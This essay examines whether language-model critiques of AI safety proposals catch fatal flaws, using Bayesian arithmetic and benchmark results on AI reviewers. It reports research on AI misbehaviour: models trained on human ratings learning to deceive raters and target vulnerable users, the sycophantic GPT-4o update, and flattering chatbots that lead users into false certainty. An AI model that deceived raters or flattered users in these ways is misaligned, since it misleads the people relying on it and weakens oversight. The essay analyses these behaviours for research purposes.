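# AI Critique of Safety Proposals: Does It Find Real Flaws or Create False Confidence?

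## What AI critique of a safety proposal is and how it can mislead

AI critique of safety proposals means asking a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to look for faults in a plan for making a system safe. Newcomers to AI safety paste an idea into a chatbot and ask what is wrong with it. Engineers and AI laboratories do much the same with their own designs and risk documents. Expert reviewers are scarce, while a model answers in minutes at almost no cost.

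A safety proposal is a document whose author claims that some method, design or plan makes, or would help make, a system acceptably safe. It may be a two-page forum post or a safety case, which is a structured argument with supporting evidence that engineers write to show that a system is safe enough for a given use. An AI review is any critique of such a document that a language model writes, whoever asked for it.

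An author can repair or live with most defects in a proposal. A fatal flaw is a defect that defeats the main claim. A shallow objection is a true or plausible criticism that leaves the main claim intact. A clean review is one in which the model reports no fatal flaw, even if the review is long, critical in tone, and full of shallow objections.

### The approval-rating proposal

Suppose a newcomer proposes having people rate each task an AI assistant completes from 1 to 10, then training the assistant to raise its average rating. The newcomer argues that people disapprove of harm, so an AI that maximises human approval will be safe.

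The fatal flaw is that an AI can win approval by misleading people, because raters score how a result looks to them. Suppose the assistant has failed at a task. In this made-up example, an honest report of the failure gets a 4, while a false report of success gets a 9 if the rater believes it and a 1 if the rater sees through it. If raters see through a fraction *q* of false reports, lying gets 9 − 8*q* on average, so training favours lying whenever *q* is below 5/8. Collecting more ratings does not help, because that only measures the same average more exactly. And *q* presumably falls as tasks get harder to check, which is where the newcomer most needs the method to work.

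An AI could review this proposal in two ways. In a polite review, it would call the idea elegant and timely, then ask for a sharper definition of "approval", raters from more countries, and more baselines (simpler training methods to compare against). These requests are reasonable but shallow, and the review finds no serious flaw. The newcomer could meet every request and the assistant would still learn to lie about failed tasks.

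The blunt review is shorter. Its main point is that ratings measure what people believe about a result, so an AI can raise them by improving either the result or the impression it makes, and the plan has no way to tell which happened. This shows the author why the main claim fails and that a repair would need a check that doesn't depend on the rater's impression.

The flaw matters outside the example because developers train chatbots in a similar way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards what they prefer. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models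 learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with the rest. A newcomer who tested the finished assistant on a few ordinary raters would probably see nothing wrong.

For ordinary RLHF, which uses paid annotators more than end users, the evidence is shakier. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that the training made wrong answers more convincing to human judges while barely improving accuracy. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). They found that the software in the question-answering experiment had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the answer. The automated grader was not given the story. A model trained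 this way cannot learn to answer correctly, so it learns to be convincing instead. When Chandna and colleagues gave the model and grader the full text, used a newer base model and made some smaller fixes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training and the misleading pattern disappeared. They did not repeat the tests with human judges, and they fixed only one of the experiments.

They do accept that, in general, optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The defensible criticism is therefore that the incentive exists, and that how far a model acts on it depends on how well the graders can check its answers. This refutes the newcomer's proposal, which promised safety from approval alone, but it does not show that training on human ratings is useless.

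### Finding the flaw and believing the review

An AI review can go wrong in two ways. The model may miss important flaws, and the author may change their confidence in the proposal too much or too little after reading the review. Research on one problem does not settle the other, because a better reviewer does not necessarily produce better-informed authors.

Either review could leave the newcomer too confident. The newcomer might read the blunt review, decide that deception is a problem for later versions, and stay as confident as before. After the polite review, the newcomer might spend a weekend tightening definitions and adding baselines, and become more confident because the document has been reviewed and visibly improved. This is false confidence, meaning confidence in a proposal beyond what the author's evidence, including the reviews, supports. It differs from being wrong, since an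 author whose plan happens to work may still have had no good grounds for trusting it.

OpenAI had a similar failure with tests and human testers rather than AI reviews. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o whose changes included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes may have contributed to this shift, and the ratings had probably amplified it. Before launch, the automated evaluations had looked good and a small group of trial users had liked the model. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and launched the update, which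 it later called the wrong decision. No evaluation in the launch process had tested for sycophancy, so the good results were little evidence that the model was free of it.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers measure quite different behaviors under that name. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several, including agreeing with false statements, endorsing what a user did in a quarrel, and failing to push back on how a user frames a situation. The last is probably the one to watch for in reviews of proposals. The polite review could mislead the newcomer even if every sentence in it were true, because the model accepted the newcomer's framing that ratings stand for safety and suggested improvements within it.

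The newcomer's own idea is the likely cause of this behaviour. *Position* (2026) describes how models learn to affirm when the people who label training data reward affirmation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) adds that sycophancy raises users' trust in the model, so authors may most readily believe the reviews that deserve the least weight.

Even without flattery, a model can give an undeserved clean review because it doesn't see the problem. Asking another model may not help, since the two may have a shared blind spot, a flaw they both miss for the same reason. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives reasons to expect such overlap in AI-produced safety research: the systems doing the work may share weights (the learned numbers that make up a model),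 training data and training methods. It gives the example of ten papers that each offer evidence that a new AI is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. If all ten rest on one unproven theory of how such systems behave, together they justify far less confidence than ten independent results would. Three clean reviews from similar chatbots have the same weakness, and a newcomer has no way of telling how many independent opinions they amount to.

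### Why safety proposals are hard to check

A mathematician can check a proof line by line or have a computer do it, and a programmer can run the code. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks crisp, meaning that success is verifiable and experts agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, though some are still easy to judge, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. The worrying ones are those on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research includes many of them.

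In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research a little differently, by how people evaluate it. People judge some research only by whether a number went up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts, or whether the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, which for Carlsmith includes philosophy and futurism, people have no experiment or formal check available when they judge the work, so they have to rely on thinking and arguing. Carlsmith counts the development and criticism of safety approaches that can't yet be tested as conceptual research, and considers humanity's record in this kind of research fairly weak.

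Safety proposals are hard to evaluate partly because many concern systems that do not exist yet. Researchers cannot test whether a future AI would do serious damage if given the chance, so they use stand-ins such as honesty tests, weaker models, and models deliberately given bad habits. Someone then has to judge how well the results apply to the future system, which is itself a fuzzy task. For example, if an assistant is honest when its raters can check its work, that is only weak evidence that a more capable one will be honest when they cannot.

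Other sciences survive poor judgement because evidence eventually corrects it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and then special relativity led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues contrast this case with safety research, where the mistake in an over-optimistic assessment may come to light only after someone has deployed the dangerous system.

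Experts cannot simply settle whether a critique is right, because they disagree with each other. In *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, experienced researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time when they first compared AI safety research proposals, about what chance would give. Disagreement this large makes it hard to say even what a correct review would have contained.

The flaw may also lie outside the document. The shortened stories in the experiment by Wen and colleagues appear nowhere in their paper. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found them by reading the code and rerunning the training. A model given only the text could at best have flagged a possible problem.

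This applies to some proposals more than others. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about safety research based on experiments, and points out that ideas people could once only argue about have become testable as models improved. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can score, but warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The approval-rating proposal can be only partly tested. Williams and Carroll could test the incentive to deceive in simulation, but the claim that approval would keep a far more capable AI safe remains a matter of argument.

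When a reviewer names a specific way a plan could fail, the author can examine it. Most readers can confirm the arithmetic about false reports without special training. A clean review gives the author nothing similar to check, because the author can't inspect flaws the model didn't think of.

### Amateur and professional authors

How much this matters depends on who wrote the proposal. Amateurs working outside any research group have poor odds of producing a good one. The closest thing to a count comes from an open contest in early 2022, when the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, asked for ways to get a model to report honestly what it knows, a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32 (16%) and honourable mentions to another 24, so 28% received some recognition.

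Under the rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a winning strategy only had to handle the counterexamples that the organisers had already described, so that a critic would need a new one to break it. A strategy could therefore win a prize without working. Entrants also had a detailed statement of the problem and the known failures, which the author of an unprompted idea usually lacks. The contest was open to anyone, so its figures don't describe amateurs alone, but probably well below 16% of newcomers' proposals have no fatal flaw.

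Professionals' proposals start with a higher chance of being right, though not as high as their credentials might suggest. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent RLHF. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's summary of their interview (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Most professional proposals have much more modest aims, and an author who claims only to have reduced one kind of misbehaviour in one model may well be right.

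Professionals and amateurs differ more sharply in their access to other people's feedback. A researcher at a laboratory can show a draft to colleagues who have watched similar ideas fail, so an AI review is one opinion among several. Many amateurs will get no opinion except the AI's, so a clean review that a professional would give little weight can be their only outside evidence that a proposal is sound.

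Readers also need to judge how much an objection matters. A professional knows that reviewers ask nearly every paper for more baselines, and can often tell when a model has reported a flaw that is not there. A newcomer may take a page of small corrections as a sign that the project is almost ready, or may abandon a decent project because of a mistaken objection in confident technical language. Even the blunt review needs a reader who understands how widely its objection applies. A newcomer might respond to it by adding a second AI to check the assistant's reports for honesty, and train that one on people's ratings too. A professional would probably ask straight away who would check the second AI.

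## How much a review should change an author's confidence

A clean review is some evidence that a proposal has no fatal flaw. The confidence this justifies depends on how likely a fatal flaw was beforehand, how often the reviewer catches such flaws, and how often it reports one that isn't there. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines these three quantities.

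### The chance of a flaw after a clean review

Let *p* be the chance of a fatal flaw before the review. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of fatal flaws that the reviewer names. A false alarm is a reported flaw that is not there, and *f* is the chance that the reviewer alleges a fatal flaw in a sound proposal. Among many proposals by similar authors, a fraction *p*(1 − *d*) are flawed and get a clean review anyway, while a fraction (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) are sound and get one. The chance that a proposal with a clean review is flawed is therefore

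*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose first that the reviewer never raises false alarms, so *f* = 0. For a newcomer, *p* = 0.9 is a reasonable guess, given that only 16% of entries won a prize in the Alignment Research Center's contest. The best AI reviewer in *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of automated peer review, detected roughly 60% of critical flaws, which gives *d* = 0.6. Out of 100 such proposals, 90 have a fatal flaw. The reviewer catches 54 of these and misses 36, and it also passes the ten sound ones. Since 36 of the 46 clean reviews are for flawed proposals, a clean review lowers the chance of a fatal flaw from 0.9 to 0.78. With a much weaker reviewer (*d* = 0.12), the chance falls only to 0.89.

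Suppose a professional whose proposals are sound half the time gets the same review. With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.6, the chance of a fatal flaw drops to 0.29. The review is equally strong evidence for both authors, since it multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − *d*, or 0.4. But the professional can be fairly confident, while the newcomer should still expect the plan to fail. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same relationship for mathematical solutions that pass an imperfect checker, which are more likely to be wrong when a weaker model wrote them.

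False alarms make a clean review slightly less reassuring in this formula. At *f* = 0.3, the newcomer's figure rises from 0.78 to 0.84. If *f* equals *d*, the reviewer condemns sound and flawed proposals equally often, so a clean review should not change the author's confidence. The formula assumes that a reviewer who misses the real flaw in a bad proposal does not report a different, invented fatal flaw. If it invents fatal flaws as often in those proposals as in sound ones, the factor 1 − *f* applies to both groups and cancels out, giving the same figures as *f* = 0.

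An author using the formula has to supply *p*, and most people are reluctant to put their own idea in a category where nine out of ten fail. A newcomer who starts at 0.2 will get to 0.09 after one clean review. The arithmetic is correct, but the newcomer's starting estimate was already overconfident.

The detection rate is also hard to estimate, because a rate measured on one kind of document may not hold for another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the error rates of AI judges can depend on the behaviour of the AI agents they grade, so a rate measured on one agent does not in general apply to another. Similarly, a rate measured on conference papers is unlikely to carry over exactly to a forum post about systems that nobody has built.

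### Several clean reviews

An author can also ask more models to review the proposal. If each has a detection rate of 0.6 and their misses are independent, the probability that three models all miss a given flaw is 0.4³, or 0.064. Three clean reviews would then lower the newcomer's chance of a fatal flaw to 0.37.

Suppose instead that 30% of fatal flaws are invisible to every model. To keep the average detection rate at 0.6, each model must catch about 86% of the rest. A single review is exactly as informative as before, but later reviews add very little.

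| Clean reviews | Chance of a fatal flaw if misses are independent | Chance if 30% of fatal flaws are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.73 |

The figure stays at about 0.73 however many models the newcomer asks. The 30% is an assumption, but not an extreme one. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports that a third of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges was worth about two independent ones.

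This can happen even when the blind spot is only partial. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) proved that repeating one method of looking for faults is always less effective than independence would predict, unless every fault is equally hard to find. Let *m* be the chance that one application of the method misses a particular fault. Two applications both miss it with probability *m*². Averaged over all faults, *m*² exceeds the square of the average *m* by the variance of *m*. A flaw that the first reviewer missed is probably a hard one, so the second will probably miss it too.

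Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment on simulated railway-signalling programs, in which computer science students looked for 16 planted faults, some by reading the code and others by running tests. On average, a reader missed 43% of the faults and a tester 48%. The researchers estimated that two readers would both miss 24%, compared with 18% if their misses were independent. A reader and a tester would both miss only 19%, even though testers did worse on their own, because the two methods tended to miss different faults. For example, 15% of readers and 94% of testers missed one fault, while 81% of readers and 28% of testers missed another.

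This is a reason to use a different kind of check instead of a fourth chatbot. For the approval-rating proposal, that might be a small simulation like Williams and Carroll's, where the deception appears in the trained model's behaviour, so reviewers don't have to think of it while reading the proposal. It might also be a review by someone who has watched similar plans fail.

An author with several reviews should also be careful about treating them as votes. Suppose each of five independent reviews has a 40% chance of naming some flaw. At least one will name it 92% of the time, but a majority will only 32% of the time, so an author who dismisses objections raised by a minority of reviews will usually miss the flaw. Iyengar found a related effect when judges vote on answers. Taking a majority among more judges lowers the share of accepted answers that are right if it multiplies wrong acceptances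 by a larger factor than right ones. Real AI judges met this condition on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

Pooling every objection also increases false alarms. If each review has a 30% chance of raising a false alarm, five reviews will raise at least one against 83% of sound proposals. The author then has to examine the objections on their merits.

### Revising until the review comes back clean

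Authors seldom stop at the first review. They usually change whatever the model objected to and resubmit the draft until the model finds no fatal flaws. The proposal may improve, but a clean review at the end of this process is weaker evidence that it is sound than a clean review of a first draft would be.

A flawed proposal can eventually get a clean review by luck. Suppose that the edits are cosmetic and that each new review has a fresh 60% chance of naming the flaw. A flawed proposal then has a 92% chance of getting at least one clean review within five attempts. A colleague who hears only that the newcomer's proposal got a clean review within five attempts should put the chance of a flaw at 0.89, almost where it started. The newcomer, who saw the earlier reviews, has even less reason to be reassured. If the reviewer never raises false alarms, the first objection already showed that the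 proposal was flawed, and cosmetic edits would not have fixed it.

Repeated reviews vary a good deal in at least one field, software security. Snyk (2026), a security company, had Claude look for vulnerabilities in the same code five times with the same prompt. Of 161 distinct findings that did not match Snyk's own reference list, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five. Findings that matched the list were stable. Some of the inconsistent findings may have been false alarms, so when a second review doesn't repeat an objection, the objection may have been wrong or the second review may have missed a real flaw.

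Revision can also make a flaw harder for the reviewer to detect without fixing it. After the blunt review, the newcomer might add a sentence promising to train raters to spot deception. The model may then not raise the objection again, though the assistant would still be rewarded for any lie that the trained raters miss. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose that a review has correctly named a fatal flaw and that the author's revision has a 30% chance of removing it. If the reviewer still catches an unrepaired flaw 60% of the time, a clean second review leaves a 48% chance that the flaw is there. If the rewording has cut the detection rate to 20%, that chance is 65%.

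Honest repairs are also limited, because the author can fix only the flaws the reviewer can see. A similar problem arises when a program keeps generating code until some of it passes a set of imperfect tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports that the rate of false positives, meaning wrong code that passes, rose with the number of attempts. The models solved the easy tasks early, and on the hard tasks that remained, a pass was more likely to be a false positive. Likewise, a proposal that satisfies its reviewer only on the eighth draft may address a problem where bad answers are easy to miss.

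Authors can recover some of the lost evidence by holding one reviewer back until the draft is finished. This guards against luck and against wording fitted to a particular model, but not against a blind spot both reviewers share.

### Estimating what the reviewer missed

The formula needs a detection rate, which an author can try to estimate by planting errors in the proposal and counting how many the reviewer finds. If the author plants ten and the reviewer finds six, the estimated detection rate is 0.6. If the reviewer also finds three real flaws, the proposal probably has about 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 real flaws in all, and the reviewer has missed about two.

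Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate of the rate. Finding six of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 0.31 to 0.83, which would put the newcomer's chance of a fatal flaw after a clean review between 0.86 and 0.60, respectively. Planting more errors in one document can distort the estimate, because models tend to stop after finding a few. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), the open model Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of vulnerabilities in C programs that contained one each, but 46% when each program contained nine. Newer models may be less prone to this, but it is safer to plant one error in each of several copies.

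The planted errors also have to be as hard to find as the real ones. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, trace the method to the software engineer Harlan Mills and cite a later objection that planted defects are much easier to find. The objection seems stronger for safety proposals, because newcomers can plant only mistakes they understand, and they presumably don't understand the fatal flaw in their own proposal. A high score on planted errors would then make them overestimate *d*.

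Another method uses the overlap between two reviews and requires no planted errors. Suppose one reviewer lists six flaws and another lists five, with three in common. The second reviewer found three of the first one's six, or half. If its five flaws are also half of all the flaws, the total is ten. The two lists contain eight different flaws, so both reviewers missed about two. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two list lengths divided by the number of flaws in common. Biologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

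The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose a proposal has 20 flaws: ten easy ones that each reviewer finds 80% of the time, and ten hard ones that each finds 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer will list nine flaws, with 6.5 in common, and the estimate will be about 12 because both reviewers miss most of the hard flaws. If there are flaws that neither reviewer can find, the estimate can be too low by any amount, since adding more of them wouldn't change either list.

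Tests with human inspectors support the same conclusion. Briand and colleagues compared several versions of capture-recapture using data from NASA professionals who had searched requirements documents with known defects. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be substantially too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report that the method undercounts remaining faults because software reviews do not fully meet its assumptions.

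False alarms push the estimate up instead. If two of the six flaws on one list and one of the five on the other are not real, and none of these false alarms is among the three flaws the lists share, then each list has only four real flaws and the estimate falls from ten to about five. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows that if one list is complete and correct and only 80% of the other's items are real, the estimate is exactly 25% too high. So the author needs to check every reported flaw before counting it, and to decide whether differently worded objections describe the same flaw.

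The author also can't tell from the estimate when it is wrong. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to count actions by AI agents that were missing from every log. When simulated losses fell on records one at a time, the 95% interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. When the logs lost 20% more of the actions that another record also could not capture, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time and was hardly any wider. This failure has the same cause as a shared blind spot, although missing log entries are not the same as missed flaws.

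Both methods are therefore better at showing that a review is unreliable than that it is reliable. If a model misses most of the planted errors, or two reviews find few of the same flaws, a clean review should raise the author's confidence very little. The overlap method also counts all flaws together, and most of them will be minor, so even if it estimates that only two are missing, one of them could still be fatal.

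### A rational author with a flattering reviewer

So far the reviewer's answers have not depended on what the author wants to hear. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra et al., 2026) models what happens when they do. A simulated user applies Bayes' rule perfectly to work out which of two hypotheses is true, starting at even odds. In each round, the user voices an opinion and the chatbot responds with evidence. An impartial chatbot picks true facts at random. A sycophantic chatbot, with probability π, picks whatever evidence best supports the opinion the user has just voiced.

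The user wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Early evidence may favour the false hypothesis by chance. The user expresses this view, the chatbot supports it, and the user becomes more confident and repeats it. Chandra and colleagues call this delusional spiralling when the user ends up highly confident of something false.

A chatbot can mislead the newcomer without lying. Suppose the newcomer has run many small trials of a plan, and that a trial succeeds 60% of the time if the plan is sound and 30% if it has a fatal flaw. The newcomer asks a model to review the records, and it mentions four successes. If it had picked those four trials at random, the successes would multiply the odds that the plan is sound by 2⁴ = 16, and the chance of a fatal flaw would fall from 0.9 to 0.36. But if it picked them because they were successes, they are almost no evidence, since even a flawed plan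 would have four successes among that many trials. In the simulations, a chatbot restricted to true facts still caused significantly more spiralling than an impartial one, even at π = 0.1.

One could object to the title's phrase "ideal Bayesians" because these users reason perfectly from a false belief about where their evidence comes from. *Misspecified Bayesianism*, an economics working paper, calls such a person a misspecified Bayesian. It is already well known that good reasoning from a bad premise can go wrong, but the simulation shows that a user can end up sure of a falsehood even when the premise is wrong only occasionally and every fact is true.

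Chandra and colleagues partly answer the objection with a second kind of user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to estimate how much. These users spiralled far less often, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, they still spiralled significantly more often with a chatbot that could invent evidence than with an impartial one. At higher values of π, the flattery was obvious enough for them to discount it. A chatbot that stuck to true facts misled them more than one that made things up, probably because it is harder to detect that facts have been presented selectively.

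But Bayes' rule limits how often these informed users will become confident in something false. If someone starts at even odds and has a correct model of the chatbot, they will reach 99% confidence in the false hypothesis at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they considered possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that a small increase matters when a billion people use chatbots. That is a fair point about public health, but a single author faces a larger risk from not allowing for sycophancy at all.

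The simulated users also have no source of information besides the chatbot. A real author can run an experiment or ask a colleague, and a few results that the chatbot did not select could break the loop. But real people are not perfect reasoners, and many will do worse than the simulated ones. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) objects that work of this kind explains the shift from doubt to delusion with heuristic arguments and case studies, and it offers a more formal theory of that shift.

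Chat logs provide some evidence for the feedback loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed nearly 400,000 messages between chatbots and people who had voiced delusions, many of them grandiose pseudoscientific theories. A statistical model in which the person and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the person. Because all the people studied had voiced delusions, the logs can't show how often an ordinary author would be drawn into such a loop.

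A one-off review leaves less room for a spiral than a long conversation does, but sycophancy can still make repeated clean reviews weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is sycophantic about a newcomer's idea and will approve every draft in the conversation, and that otherwise it catches fatal flaws 60% of the time. After three clean reviews, the chance of a fatal flaw is 0.83. A newcomer who treats the three reviews as independent opinions from a candid reviewer will estimate that chance at 0.37.

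## Tests on papers with known errors

Authors can't judge how much to trust a clean review without knowing how often the reviewer catches fatal flaws. Researchers can measure this directly by giving a model a document with a known error and checking whether its review identifies the error. Most researchers plant the error, while others collect papers whose authors later admitted a mistake. The documents are almost all research papers, apart from one set of grant proposals, and none are safety proposals. Detection rates range from almost zero to 90%, depending largely on the model, the prompt and the kind of error.

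### Planted errors and recent models

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, all posted after the models' training data ended. An AI model planted 357 errors of four types. Citation errors misreport what another paper found. Numerical errors make figures disagree, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. Mathematical errors include flipped signs and missing factors. General issues range from typos to an abstract that contradicts the body of the paper. Each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions.

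Nearly all of the twelve reviewing systems reviewed both sets. Each paper came in four copies, a clean one and three that normally contained four errors each. Three AI judges from different companies decided whether a review had named each error.

In the simplest set-up, a model got a one-sentence request for a referee report, which is close to what a newcomer might type. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. A clean review from one chatbot could therefore be much stronger evidence than a clean review from another. If these rates held for fatal flaws in proposals, GPT-5.5 would match the stronger reviewer in the previous section's first example, and Gemini would match the weaker one.

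| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, structured prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, structured prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, structured prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
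| Claude Code, one-sentence prompt | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Claude Code, structured prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |

Each set has only 15 papers, so most of these figures are uncertain by five to nine percentage points either way. The large gaps between models are well outside that range. Two small open models trained specifically to review papers found under 3% of the errors in either set, so a tool built for reviewing won't necessarily find errors.

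### What prompts and tools add

The structured prompt, 978 lines of instructions on what to check and how, roughly tripled Gemini's detection rate on astrophysics papers and more than quadrupled it on machine learning papers. Claude also improved substantially in both fields. GPT-5.5 hardly changed on astrophysics but gained 17 points on machine learning. An author probably doesn't need all 978 lines, since GPT-5.5 reached detection rates of 68.9% on astrophysics and 76.1% on machine learning with a concise version.

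Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used Claude Opus 4.7 in this test and could run programs and download papers. With the one-sentence prompt, it just read the paper and replied, and it found fewer errors than the same model without tools. With the structured prompt, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts across the astrophysics papers and caught 91% of the numerical errors in them, compared with 79% for the same model and prompt without tools.

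Even with the structured prompt, Claude Code never downloaded a cited paper, and it caught 27% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Skepthical, a reviewing system that Zubeldia and colleagues built from several companies' models, has to retrieve a cited paper before it checks a claim about it, and it caught 47%. This advantage disappeared on the machine-learning papers, probably because the models had already learned much of that literature in training. An author who wants a model to check sources or rerun a calculation should confirm that it did, because access to the tools made little difference on its own.

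More severe errors were generally easier to find, but the best systems also found between 57% and 73% of the subtle ones. Those systems were Skepthical and, with the structured prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Code.

### False alarms

Zubeldia and colleagues also counted the objections, or flags, that each reviewer raised against the clean copies. They define the false-positive rate as the share of flags that were clearly false. Excluding the two small open models, the rate was below 9% for every system on astrophysics papers and between 3.5% and 22.7% on machine learning papers.

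These rates are per flag, but an author with a sound paper wants to know how likely a review is to contain any false alarm. With the structured prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 69 flags against the 15 clean machine-learning papers, and nine of them (13%) were false. That is an average of 0.6 false flags per paper, and up to nine of the 15 papers could have received at least one. Neither the 13% nor the 0.6 is the *f* in the earlier formula, because *f* counts only false allegations of a *fatal* flaw.

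A reviewer can also get a low rate of false flags by making many safe, shallow objections. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags against the same papers, of which 12 were false. That was more false flags than with the structured prompt, but the rate was lower, at 9%, because GPT-5.5 also made many more general comments, which are seldom wrong.

Mathematical objections were much less reliable than the others. Across the leading models, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. A newcomer whose AI reviewer says an equation is wrong therefore has good reason to check it before abandoning the project.

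### Errors that break the main claim

Many of the errors in that test would not invalidate a paper's main claim. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) tried to plant only errors that would. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro list the main claims of papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference, then rewrite passages so that one of the claims no longer held. Five models searched the resulting 713 papers, and each could list up to ten suspect passages per paper, most serious first. GPT-5 did best, listing the planted error 39.1% of the time but ranking it first only 9.0% of the time. An author who addressed only its top objection would therefore usually have left the planted error in place.

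These figures are low partly because of how Xi and colleagues selected the errors. They dropped errors that looked too easy. For each remaining error, they had the model that wrote it look for the fault, after telling it that a claim was broken. GPT-5 found 53% of its own errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 47% of its own, and the researchers discarded these. The final test contained only errors that a strong model had already missed once. GPT-5 would presumably have found well over 39.1% of claim-breaking errors in general.

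Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, got a more encouraging result. They planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 conference papers and mapped which statements in each paper supported which others, so that they could grade each contradiction by how many steps it was from a main claim. In their system, Claude Sonnet 4 reads a paper three times, taking notes, before it writes a review. Over four reviews of each paper, the system caught more than 70% of the contradictions that directly affected a main claim, and generally a smaller share of those further away.

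That was about four times as many as the next-best existing system caught. But the existing systems ran on OpenAI models, and one of them improved considerably when Teo and colleagues switched it to Claude Sonnet 4. The change of model and the repeated reading both seem to have helped.

Errors that contradict a paper's main claims may be easier to find than other damaging errors. Authors state their main claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so a contradiction of one probably shows up in several places. Some of the planted text was also awkward, and people who examined 50 of the contradictions judged that 34% did not flow from the neighbouring sentences. The newcomer's approval-rating proposal offers no such clues, because nothing in it contradicts the claim that approval produces safety.

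### Faulty reasoning in the reviews of older models

The most pessimistic result comes from Dycke and Gurevych's *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025). They treated a paper's argument as a chain from results to conclusions to overall findings, and had a model break one link, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause or shrinking an improvement that a conclusion depended on. This produced 391 faulty versions of 133 papers. For comparison, they made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as switching from American to British spelling.

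The AI reviewers included GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, two DeepSeek models and several systems built for reviewing. For each of them, faulty reasoning did not lead to significantly more comments about soundness, fewer positive statements or lower scores than harmless edits did.

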